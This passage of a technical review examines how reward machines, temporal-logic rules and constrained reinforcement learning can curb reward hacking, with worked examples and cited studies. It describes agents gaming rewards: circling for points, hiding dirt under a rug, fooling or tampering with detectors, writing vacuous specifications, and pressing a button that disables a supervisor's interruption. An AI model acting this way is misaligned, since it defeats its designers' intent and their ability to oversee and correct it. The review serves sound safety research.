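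Demonstrations of other errands can help show which places are forbidden. If the person walks through the mail room to collect a parcel, the mail room can't be forbidden. Kim and colleagues used this idea in 2023 to learn constraints shared by several tasks. Without such variety, someone who knows the rules has to review the inferred bans. The problem is worse if the reward is also unknown, because the person might be avoiding the short route only because its reward is low.

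### Can a person check the result?

Creus Castanyer and colleagues say their generated machines are easy to interpret and modify, and a person noticed the missing case of the dropped key. But this was an observation by the researchers who built the system, not a test with ordinary users.

User studies of temporal logic are less encouraging. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of common misunderstandings of LTL, warns that if users misread their own formula, the software will still enforce it. *STL* (2023) tested whether people can use formal specifications to check a system's behaviour, with participants ranging from formal-methods experts to people with no training in the field. It concludes that temporal-logic specifications are not inherently easy to interpret, and that experts are overconfident about how readable they are. A three-state diagram may well be easier to read than a formula,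 but these findings are a reason to test that with users.

I would trust a check that uses examples more. A reviewer can decide what the machine should output for a few runs, including rare ones such as breaking a decoration before fetching coffee, and then compare that with its actual output. This can expose a missing transition that is easy to overlook in a diagram.

The reviewer also has to test the detectors on real images, because a correct reward machine can depend on an inaccurate detector. In 59% of images from RM-VLM's robot-arm tests, the vision model correctly judged whether the window was fully open. Always answering "no" would have been correct in 64%.

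## Do these specifications reduce reward hacking?

Even a correct specification with accurate event detectors reduces reward hacking only if it removes the agent's reason to do the wrong thing, or lets someone notice the problem in time. It could do this in three ways:

- **Paying once and in order.** A reward machine can pay for each stage of a task once, so repeating a stage earns nothing.
- **Limits that reward can't outweigh.** Under a penalty, enough extra reward makes a violation worthwhile. Under a limit, no amount of reward does.
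- **Inspection.** People or software can check an explicit specification for mistakes before training.

### The boat that circled for points

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known test case, a boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon instead of finishing the race. Players of the video game, CoastRunners, score by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress round the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

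In a toy version, a loop takes 10 steps and pays 3, while finishing takes 50 steps and pays 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are:

- Circling for ever: 3 × 0.99¹⁰ / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 28
- Finishing: 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 6

The designer could raise the reward for finishing, but it would have to exceed about 47, and a longer course would need a larger reward.

A reward machine can remove the incentive to loop instead. Suppose the course has four checkpoints, which the boat reaches on steps 10, 20, 30 and 40. The machine gives a reward of 1 when the boat reaches the next checkpoint and 10 when it crosses the finishing line after all four. Passing the same checkpoint again doesn't change the machine's state and gives no reward. Circling through the first checkpoint is now worth 0.9 in total, compared with 9.2 for finishing.

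A well-designed scalar reward would also remove this loop. The simplest one gives a reward of 10 for finishing and nothing for hitting targets. The boat would then have little to learn from early on, but the designer could add potential-based shaping, which can't make circling worthwhile. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that wasn't potential-based and so changed the optimal policy.

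The reward machine has a clearer advantage when finishing depends on what the boat did earlier. Suppose the course is a circuit and the boat starts just beyond the finishing line. It could turn round, go back over the line and cross it again in the right direction on step 6.

| Reward | Circling for ever | Full course | Turning back over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per loop, 10 at the line | 28.4 | 6.1 | 9.4 |
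| 10 at the line only | 0 | 6.1 | 9.4 |
| Machine with ordered checkpoints | 0.9 | 9.2 | 0 |

As with the coffee errand, a reward that depends only on the boat's position and direction can't distinguish this shortcut from a full race. The reward machine's state adds the missing record of which checkpoints the boat has passed.

The designer prevents the loop by rewarding each checkpoint only once. Using a reward machine doesn't prevent it by itself, since even a one-state machine can express any Markov reward, including a flawed one.

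Inspecting a reward machine can reveal opportunities for reward hacking. If the machine has a cycle of transitions with a positive total reward, an agent may be able to collect that reward repeatedly. Software can list all such cycles. For example, there is one in a one-state machine that rewards the agent for every target it reaches. The checkpoint machine has no such cycles, so no run can earn more than 14 before discounting. A positive-reward cycle is not always a flaw, because some tasks need one, such as that of the running robot, which earned 1,000 for every lap.

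### Limits in place of weights

Suppose the boat crashes once per loop and the designer subtracts 2 from the reward for each crash. Each loop still earns a net reward of 1, so circling forever is worth about 9.5, which is more than finishing. Circling forever also incurs about 9.5 expected crashes, discounted in the same way as the reward, so a limit of one rules it out however much reward the targets give.

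Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied how hard it is to get the same effect with penalties. Their main environment, the Arena, is a small video-game world where an agent must reach a goal. They wanted the agent to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, between 0.1 and 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for every combination.

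| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | several |
| Marker, lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava, energy | 343 | 0 |

Searching over five requirements with the same number of values per weight would take 16,807 runs. A finer grid might have found good weights for three requirements, and some failures could be due to bad luck in training, since each combination was run only once. But few developers could carry out even the 343 runs.

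Roy and colleagues replaced the penalties with limits on indicator costs. An indicator cost is 1 on each step where the agent shows a given behaviour and 0 otherwise, so its average is the fraction of time the agent spends on that behaviour. Ubisoft, the games company where Roy and Girgis did this work, gives the example of letting an agent jump at most 10% of the time. A designer can choose that limit without a trial run and measure afterwards whether the agent complies. Indicator costs also avoid a common side effect of bonuses and penalties. An agent that gets a bonus on every step may prolong the episode to collect more, and one that is penalised on every step may try to end it early.

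Several limits at once can destabilise training. If the agent takes a long time to meet one limit, its Lagrange multiplier keeps growing. Roy and colleagues therefore turn the multipliers into shares:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

Each zₖ rises and falls as an ordinary multiplier would. The main reward receives the remaining share, so all the shares add up to 1. In a test, the researchers required the agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and after 7.5 million steps replaced this limit with a feasible one. Training collapsed with ordinary multipliers but stayed stable with shares.

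The agent could reach its goal while meeting any one of five limits. When it faced all five together, it met them but never learned to do the task. This may be because the main reward's share was too small. If every zₖ is 2 and a₀ is 0, for example, that share is below 3%. Roy and colleagues added a sixth requirement, to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and gave the main reward the larger of its own share and that requirement's share. In the same example, this would raise the main reward's share to 16%. The agent then reached the goal and met all the limits. The method also worked with four limits on a larger map with buildings and rough terrain, where training took up to 50 million steps.

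These results show that limits can be much easier to set than weights. They are weaker evidence about reward hacking, because the researchers already knew which behaviours they wanted to prevent. Ubisoft also describes an agent for the combat game *For Honor* that learned to exploit a weakness in the game's built-in AI by running away and ambushing its opponent. A limit on running away might have prevented this, but a designer would have had to anticipate the behaviour first.

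### A robot that hides the dirt

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built an environment with a deliberate loophole. A robot moves around a 5×5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts squares that look clean, including covered ones. The true reward is the number of patches the robot puts in the bin.

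One agent learned from the sensor alone. A second also received a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt, and another penalty of 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Neither saw the true reward during training.

| Agent | Final proxy reward | True reward (maximum 4) | Times it covered dirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor only | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Sensor and penalties | 23 | 2 | 0 |

The sensor gave both agents the same score, so a designer who looked only at that number would have seen no difference.

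The study's most interesting result is an accounting identity. The cost is 1 for each event that triggers a penalty, and each patch of dirt can end up in one of four ways:

| Outcome | Gain in proxy reward | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Covered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picked up and delivered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Picked up but not delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the gain in proxy reward equals the true reward plus the cost, so the same holds for the totals over an episode. For the second agent, the proxy gain was 3, the true reward 2 and the cost 1. The cost is therefore the amount by which the sensor overstates the robot's work. If a hard limit kept the cost at or below K in every episode, the true reward in each episode would be at least the proxy gain minus K.

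The identity also shows how little of this result depends on a constraint. The penalty never changed during training, so the agent maximised an ordinary scalar reward. Leaving aside discounting and the shaping reward, its total was

proxy gain − 2 × cost = true reward − cost

With a penalty of 1 instead of 2, this would equal the true reward. The designer could reconstruct the true reward from the sensor and the costs because they knew every exploit in advance. If the robot could also sweep dirt out of the door, the sensor would record a gain with no delivery and no cost, and the two rewards would no longer be equal.

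Discounting can also make a fixed penalty too small. The robot gains 1 when it picks up dirt, but the penalty for not delivering it comes at the end. With the study's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that arrives 14 steps later counts as 0.98. Picking up dirt and never delivering it can therefore give a higher return than leaving it on the floor, although delivering it gives a higher return still.

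Osei reports that the second agent neither covered nor abandoned dirt, but a cost of 1 with no covering means it finished the episode carrying a patch it hadn't delivered. This may have happened partly because the agent's input contained no step counter, so it couldn't tell when the episode was about to end. The first agent's figures are also slightly inconsistent. The grid starts with 20 squares that look clean, so a final score of 23 implies a gain of 3, but the study reports 2.

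The two agents also differed in more than the penalties. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations and the agent's true reward fell back towards the first agent's level, so the penalties alone were apparently not enough. Both agents were trained and tested on a single layout, so the experiment shows that the method can work in one small, fully understood environment.

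### Exploits that nobody listed

Toro Icarte and colleagues, who invented reward machines, warn that a designer may forget to penalise a harmful side effect or that an agent may find an unintended way to earn reward. They write that reward machines "in general do not address this problem", though the machines may make tasks with several stages easier to specify.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, similarly argues that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still hack the reward. Under a limit on crashes, for example, the boat could learn to circle the lagoon without hitting anything, and it would still never finish. Singha proposes a competing method, so the paper's comparisons call for some caution, but this argument doesn't depend on them.

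Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that constrained reinforcement learning "simply shifts the difficulty" from the reward to the constraints and weights. This is true of exploits nobody has thought of, but the Arena results suggest that the shift is worth making for known ones.

Whether these specifications help also depends on the kind of exploit. Dharna and colleagues separate cases in which an agent games its training signal from cases in which it breaks the intended rules of its environment. Ordered checkpoints help with the first kind when the agent exploits repeated or misplaced rewards. A limit or a shield can help with the second, but only for rules the designer has written down.

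### Why imperfect rewards are almost always hackable

Skalse and colleagues show that a proxy can rarely be both simpler than the true reward and safe to optimise. They call two rewards hackable if some change of policy increases the expected return under one and reduces it under the other. Over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return.

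Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, while the proxy ignores the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is safe, because an improvement in the proxy score never reduces the number of clean rooms. Probabilities change this:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic with probability 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
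| Clean the attic with probability 0.5, and always clean the kitchen | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Moving from the second policy to the first raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

The proof relies on expected return being linear in the occupancy measure, which means that each reward's expected return increases fastest in one direction. If these directions differ for the proxy and true rewards, some small change to the policy increases one return and decreases the other. The argument works for any set of policies that allows small changes in every direction. Considering only policies with nearly the highest proxy return doesn't prevent this, because that set still allows such changes.

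A safety limit usually doesn't help either. If some policy stays strictly below the limit, small changes to it are also allowed, so the theorem still applies to the policies that meet the limit. The theorem also applies to reward machines, since they give an ordinary reward on the product MDP.

With a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, it may not be possible to change a policy slightly. Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward then has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, provided that the policies don't all behave identically. But the designer would still have to find that proxy, and one that seems natural may be hackable. In the house example, a proxy that counts only the attic is hackable even for deterministic policies.

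The theorem is strict, as its authors acknowledge. One misordered pair of policies is enough to fail, as in the earlier results about ranking policies. The theorem also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which are unlikely to do harm. It therefore doesn't predict how often hacking will happen. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to restrict the policies an agent can learn, limit how hard it optimises, or use something other than reward maximisation.

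### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues restrict the agent without listing its possible exploits. They start with a base policy that already behaves acceptably, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and discourage the agent from behaving very differently. They also define reward hacking less strictly, as optimising the proxy in a way that leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earns.

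Their method assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the states and actions the base policy visits. In one of their tests, self-driving cars join human traffic, and the proxy is average speed. In normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter journey times. But an agent that maximises average speed learns to block the motorway's on-ramps, so that motorway traffic flows freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation doesn't capture this behaviour.

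To measure how far a policy has moved, Laidlaw and colleagues compare its occupancy measure μ with the base policy's, μ₀:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1

They then prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Both gains are measured from the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. If the part in square brackets is positive, the true reward must have improved.

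Suppose that r is 0.8 and the base policy spends 1% of its time stopped on ramps. If a new policy spends 2% of its time there and divides the rest in the same proportions as before, the square-root term is about 0.06, so a modest proxy gain is enough to guarantee an improvement. If the new policy spends half its time there, the term is about 3.0, so the proxy would have to improve by three standard deviations.

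In practice, the agent maximises the proxy return minus a multiple of √χ². This is a penalty, but a limit on χ² would use the same bound. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on four control tasks and a language model. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Watering tomatoes |
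|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, close to the base policy's actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, close to the base policy's occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Limiting changes in the occupancy measure worked better than limiting changes in the actions. In the glucose task, the proxy reward gives too much weight to the price of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes similar actions, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

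These are the strongest experimental results here against exploits that nobody had written into a constraint. They somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because the table uses the best of several penalty strengths for each method, and a designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the best one that way. However, the occupancy penalties worked well over a fairly wide range of strengths.

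The designer also has to know r. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) argue in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the earlier method gives only a weak guarantee in the worst case. They train the agent against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. The two methods penalise distance about equally when r is 0.9, with coefficients of 0.48 for the new method and 0.44 for the old, but the new method penalises distance much more heavily when the proxy is poor (3.18 against 0.95 when r is 0.3). The new method also subtracts a term from χ², so its penalty is somewhat smaller than the coefficients suggest. It had better worst-case returns in all five environments tested. One version expresses the worst-case reward as weights on known features, so a person can see which aspects of the proxy leave the policy most vulnerable.

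Neither guarantee covers states and actions that the base policy never visits, because the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward could be there. Staying close to the base policy can also rule out good behaviour absent from that policy. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the occupancy method achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, where the base policy was far from the best one, the method achieved only 11%.

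## How can an agent still exploit a formal specification?

The checkpoints and limits in the previous section mostly blocked exploits that the designer had foreseen. An agent can also satisfy every rule as written and do something nobody wanted. It may avoid the situation a rule covers, cause harm that no rule mentions, exploit a detector's mistakes, or commit as many violations as a limit allows. Sometimes the designer wrote the wrong rule.

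### Satisfying a rule by avoiding it

Suppose the office manager writes "whenever you collect coffee, deliver it to the office":

G (coffee → F office)

The arrow means "if … then", so a robot can satisfy the formula on every run by standing still and never collecting coffee. The incentive to stand still gets stronger if the specification also forbids breakages and carrying coffee has a 5% chance of causing one. The idle robot then satisfies both rules with probability 1, while a robot that delivers coffee satisfies them with probability 0.95.

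Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. To detect it, verification tools replace part of the formula with true or false, whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. Replacing "office" with "false" reduces the formula to G ¬coffee, which means that coffee is never collected. The idle run still passes, so its success did not depend on the delivery requirement. A run that collects and delivers coffee now fails, which shows that the requirement mattered for that run.

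Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, uses this test to score learned policies by the share of their successful runs that would still pass the harder formula. A robot that delivers coffee in 30% of its successful runs and stands still in the rest scores 0.7. Bacchiani also computes the lowest score any successful policy could have, which shows whether the environment forces the vacuity or the agent happened to learn it.

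Bacchiani trained agents to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, using three different rewards and 50 agents for each. The agents could take a route through an activation square, which obliged them to visit a reset square later, or an equally short route that avoided both squares. Agents that earned reward only for satisfying the formula scored 0.24 higher on vacuity, on average, than agents with similar success and task reward. Agents with an additional shaping reward scored 0.17 lower. The shaping left the set of optimal policies unchanged, so it affected only which of several equally good policies the agents found. In a taxi task, every agent avoided the situation that triggered a maintenance visit, so none showed whether it would make the visit.

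Bacchiani proves that deleting a clause and retraining can give a misleading answer about whether the clause influenced the agent. A policy that is certain to satisfy the full formula is also certain to satisfy the weaker formula without the clause, so it is optimal for both. The two trained agents may therefore differ only because they found different optimal policies. Of 4,526 parts of 173 published specifications, only 631 passed even the basic checks for such an experiment.

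A designer who knows about the problem can easily fix it by adding F coffee to the specification. To find the problem, the designer can use a model checker, which searches a model of the building for a run with given properties. If the designer searches for a run that satisfies the specification without a delivery, the checker would return one in which the robot stays idle. The designer can also start some test runs with coffee already in the robot's hands, so that the rule applies.

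These checks still need a person's judgment, because vacuity is sometimes what the designer wants. An agent best satisfies "if you break a decoration, report it" by never breaking one, and a bonus for exercising that rule would reward breakages. Bacchiani's scores can also be computed exactly only in small environments, so in larger ones a designer would have to estimate them from sampled runs.

### Training a model that writes specifications

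A specification written by a language model can also be vacuous. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The specification "ensures true", for example, permits any output, so every program satisfies it.

Their reward gives 0.05 for output that contains usable code, 0.15 if the code compiles and 0.30 if the verifier proves that the program meets the specification. A verified specification can earn up to 0.50 more for rejecting wrong outputs from a prepared set. Without further safeguards, some typical results would be:

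| Specification | Reward |
|---|---|
| Meaningful, but fails verification | 0.20 |
| "ensures true" | 0.50 |
| Verified, and rejects 6 of 10 wrong outputs | 0.80 |

An empty specification would earn more than a meaningful one that narrowly failed, so a model could learn to write empty ones. Huang and colleagues therefore set the reward to 0 for trivial specifications. The wrong outputs help catch specifications that are too weak in less obvious ways. For a program that returns the largest number in a list, a specification might require only that the result be at least as large as every element. It would then accept the wrong output 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.

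An office manager could do the same by listing runs that the specification should reject, including one in which the robot stands still. But such a list covers only the failures someone thought of. SpecRL also gets its correct outputs by running the program, so a specification that accurately describes a faulty program can get full marks.

### Harm that no event describes

Suppose part of the office floor is covered in wet paint. A route across the paint takes 8 steps and breaks no decorations, while the safe route takes 10. The robot walks through the paint because that route's return is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, compared with 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 for the safe route.

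None of the formalisms prevents this kind of exploitation by itself. The labelling function has no event for paint, so paint cannot appear in any formula. The office reward machine therefore makes the same transitions on both routes. In a CMDP the cost is 0, which satisfies any limit, and a shield built from the decoration rule would not block the route with the paint.

One of Bacchiani's tests shows how much a specification depends on someone identifying the harm. In a small published environment, a supervisor may interrupt the agent, and a button disables the interruption. The task reward favoured pressing the button, and 47 of the 50 agents trained on that reward alone pressed it. When a formula forbade pressing it, none of the agents did, under either of the two rewards based on the formula. To write that formula, someone had to know about the button and define an event for it.

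A general penalty for changing the building would discourage the robot from disturbing wet paint, even if the designer never mentioned paint. But it would also penalize moving the coffee, so the designer would have to say which changes are acceptable. Keeping the robot close to a trusted policy, as in the previous section, helps only if that policy avoids wet paint.

Another approach, used in inverse reward design, treats the specification as evidence of what the designer wants. The manager wrote the rules for a building without wet paint, so the lack of a rule about it doesn't imply permission. Suppose the robot thinks there is some chance that walking on the paint is as bad as a delivery is good. If it would reach the paint on step 3, the possible harm is discounted to 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, while the shortcut gains only 0.08. The robot should avoid the paint if the chance of harm is above about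 11%, or ask the manager first.

This requires the robot to notice the paint and to recognise that whoever wrote the rules did not have it in mind. A robot that observes only its square can do neither. The calculation also requires a penalty for the harm, which the manager already had trouble choosing. If the robot assumes too high a penalty, it will stop at every new rug.

### Fooling a detector and tampering with it

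A detector that works well in ordinary use can fail once an agent is trained on rewards that depend on it. Suppose the robot's camera mistakes a poster of a coffee cup for real coffee. Before training, the robot passes the poster once in a thousand steps, so the poster adds only 0.1 percentage points to the measured error rate. But a route past the poster to the office takes 5 steps and earns a return of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, while a real delivery earns 0.35. After training, the robot passes the poster on every run, and all its "coffee" detections are false.

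Methods for randomly noisy labels don't solve this, because they rely on error rates that stay the same when the agent's behaviour changes.

Huang and colleagues saw something similar when they removed the verification step from their reward. One model's specifications then rejected 29% of wrong outputs, up from 22% with the full reward. But the share of specifications that passed verification fell below its level before reinforcement learning, already under 2%. The model had learned to do well on a finite set of tests by writing specifications that were useless for verification.

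The poster makes an unaltered detector give the wrong answer, whereas tampering changes the detector or what happens to its output. The robot might cover the camera before breaking a decoration, or change the reward machine's stored state to "has coffee". A more accurate detector would help with the poster but not with a covered lens. The usual theory doesn't model tampering because it treats the labelling function as fixed. SpecRL guards against a form of tampering by giving no reward if the model alters the program or adds an "assume" statement, which makes the verifier accept a claim without proof.

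The best remedy I know of for an agent fooling the detector is adversarial testing. The designer trains a second agent to produce false detections, has people label the results correctly, adds them to the detector's training data and repeats the process. This catches only the errors that the second agent finds, and the main agent may find others.

The designer should therefore also check detections from the trained agent. In the poster example, a few checks would reveal the problem, since every detection is false. But if the agent exploited the detector in only one run in a hundred, checking 20 random runs would miss it 82% of the time. Any further training can change the behaviour again, so the designer has to repeat the checks afterwards.

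The designer can protect the detector's software and the stored machine state from tampering by keeping them on a computer that the robot can't access. The camera is harder to protect because it has to be in the same building as the robot.

### Using the whole allowance

A limit doesn't reward the robot for doing better than required, so the robot may use the whole allowance for a small gain. In the earlier training example, the limit is one breakage in ten runs, and taking the short route as often as the limit permits raises the return only from 0.35 to 0.368. The robot breaks a decoration in one run out of ten for a 5% gain, which may be far from what the manager meant by "at most".

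Discounting can loosen a limit on breakages, because later breakages count for less. Suppose the quickest route on a longer errand breaks a decoration on step 22. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted cost is 0.9²² ≈ 0.098, so a limit of 0.1 would let the robot break the decoration on every run. Counting breakages without discounting removes this loophole.

Adding a small penalty for violations within the limit doesn't help in this example. With a penalty below 0.18 per breakage, the robot still causes one breakage in ten runs, and a larger penalty makes it avoid the short route altogether, so the limit no longer matters. A penalty is more useful if the building has several shortcuts, because it can stop the robot from breaking something to save a single step while still allowing breakages that save many steps.

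A better test is to train under several limits and measure how much reward the agent loses under each. In the earlier tests with different budgets, a designer could tighten the simulated runner's limit with almost no loss of reward, but on the crowded goal task someone would have to decide how much reward to give up for safety.

### How often people get formulas wrong

*Little Tricky Logic* began after two of its authors attended a talk on planning for robots with LTL. The speaker's introduction to the logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team then surveyed students in a logic course and experienced researchers over two years. In the second round, 57 students got 23% of their translations from LTL to English wrong, and 47% from English to LTL. For 29 researchers who had used LTL before, the figures were 15% and 28%.

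The most common mistake in writing was to leave out "always". In the office, this would turn the delivery rule into

coffee → F office

Without G, the formula applies only to the first step. The robot starts without coffee, so it satisfies the formula even if it later collects coffee and never delivers it.

The later study *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) collected more than 3,000 responses over three years. The table shows the share of wrong answers on three kinds of question. The first asked whether a given run satisfied a formula.

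| Group | Judging a run | Reading a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students on a course using LTLf, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students on the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 respondents from a research symposium on LTLf | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 students new to temporal logic | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students on that course, second survey | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The symposium group made more mistakes than the students on the LTLf course, but comparing them isn't fair because the students had just had lectures on the subject and the groups answered different numbers of questions. It is more useful to compare the tasks within each row of results, and in every row judging a run was easiest and writing a formula was hardest.

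Checking whether a specification is safe requires considering every plan it allows, not just one run. In the 2023 user study *STL*, 62 people saw rules for a robot playing capture the flag and judged whether every plan that followed the rules would win. With three answers to choose from, they were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. When the rules allowed losing plans, participants were wrong more often than right. This is the worst kind of error for safety because the reviewer approves a specification with a loophole. Replacing the formula with English text or a decision tree made no significant difference.

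Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on this in a follow-up, also called *STL*, with 55 participants. Some had to construct example plans before answering, and some of those also got feedback on whether their plans followed the rules. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. Neither version of the exercise made a significant difference. The scoring may have slightly disadvantaged the feedback group, since it counted an answer as wrong if a participant gave up on constructing a plan and guessed.

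Choosing the examples for people seems to work better. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK that starts with several candidate formulas, which a language model can write. PICK then finds runs on which the candidates disagree and asks the user to accept or reject each run. For the coffee rule, the candidates might be:

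| Candidate | Robot stands still | Robot collects coffee on step 2 and keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| coffee → F office | accepts | accepts |
| G (coffee → F office) | accepts | rejects |
| F coffee ∧ G (coffee → F office) | rejects | rejects |

A manager who rejects both runs has ruled out the first two formulas without reading any LTL. (PICK waits for two votes against a candidate before removing it, in case the user makes a mistake.)

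Prasad and colleagues tested PICK with 50 people per group. On two of four problems with regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, people who chose directly from a list were right 22% and 26% of the time, while people who used PICK were right between 60% and 72% of the time. On one of the other two problems, PICK made no significant difference. In the LTL study, novices using PICK did as well as people trained in LTL.

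The study used only clear problem descriptions, so it doesn't show how well PICK handles vague ones. PICK can report that none of the candidates fits, which is safer than letting users accept the closest one. But it searches only for runs that some candidates accept and others reject. If no candidate mentions wet paint, PICK may never show the manager a run in which a robot walks through it.

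## Do these methods work for language models?

Reinforcement learning treats a language model as a policy. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. If it gives responses A and B the scores R(A) and R(B), the predicted probability that people prefer A is

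1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Training then adjusts the language model to raise its scores, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, a program can supply the reward instead. For example, the reward can be 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

Some language models also act as agents that call tools, such as a search engine or a payment system. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats each tool call as an action and includes the prompt and every earlier call and result in the state. A reward for getting approval before paying is therefore Markov, so the agent doesn't need a reward machine to supply missing memory. It still has to learn which parts of the history matter. In a preliminary test with a hidden finite-state machine, *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) found that training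 a language-model agent with PPO neither created nor erased an internal record of the machine's state.

### Separate scores for help and harm

If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer. A labeller who can pick only one winner has to decide how much each quality counts. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two judgements and turned the problem into a CMDP:

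1. Labellers rank responses by helpfulness and, separately, by harmlessness. They also mark each response as safe or unsafe, and a safe one must pose no risk in any of 14 categories.
2. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings.
3. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that unsafe responses tend to score above zero and safe ones below.
4. The language model learns to maximise the average reward, while a Lagrange multiplier rises and falls to keep the average cost within a limit, as in the primal-dual loop.

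The researchers first wrote the constraint as a cost of at most zero for every response, but that was too hard to enforce, so they limited the average cost instead. Very safe responses can then offset harmful ones, though adding a constant to the average cost makes the limit stricter.

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. Human labellers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The final model also gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness in human comparisons, which on the usual scale corresponds to being preferred over the original about 89% of the time.

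These gains can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because every round also added new labels, and later rounds added prompts that researchers had designed to provoke harmful answers. A more informative comparison used GPT-4 to judge the adjustable multiplier against seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100. With five of the weights, the model did better on one goal but worse on the other. The two moderate weights, 1 and 2, improved the model less than the adjustable multiplier did.

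Labellers agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they gave one overall preference. A developer could collect separate labels without using a constraint.

Later methods change the type of limit or the way the model learns. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adapts direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reinforcement learning stage, and proves bounds on how far the result can exceed the limit.

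### Stopping before a score becomes misleading

A constraint can also limit the reward itself. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the wording of a reply matched a human's, and another measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. When the researchers maximised either score alone, the quality of the replies, measured by an average of other automatic metrics as a stand-in for human judgement, first rose and then fell. They call the score at which quality peaks the proxy point.

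Their best method keeps the model as close as possible to the original while holding each score at its proxy point. Each score has its own multiplier, which can become negative, so training pushes a score back down if it rises above that point.

Moskovitz and colleagues used ten runs to find the proxy points and gave ordinary PPO the same number to find good fixed weights. The constrained method produced better replies, and their quality held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% too high or too low gave worse results. Proxy points measured separately for each score also worked less well than a pair estimated together, because the two scores are correlated.

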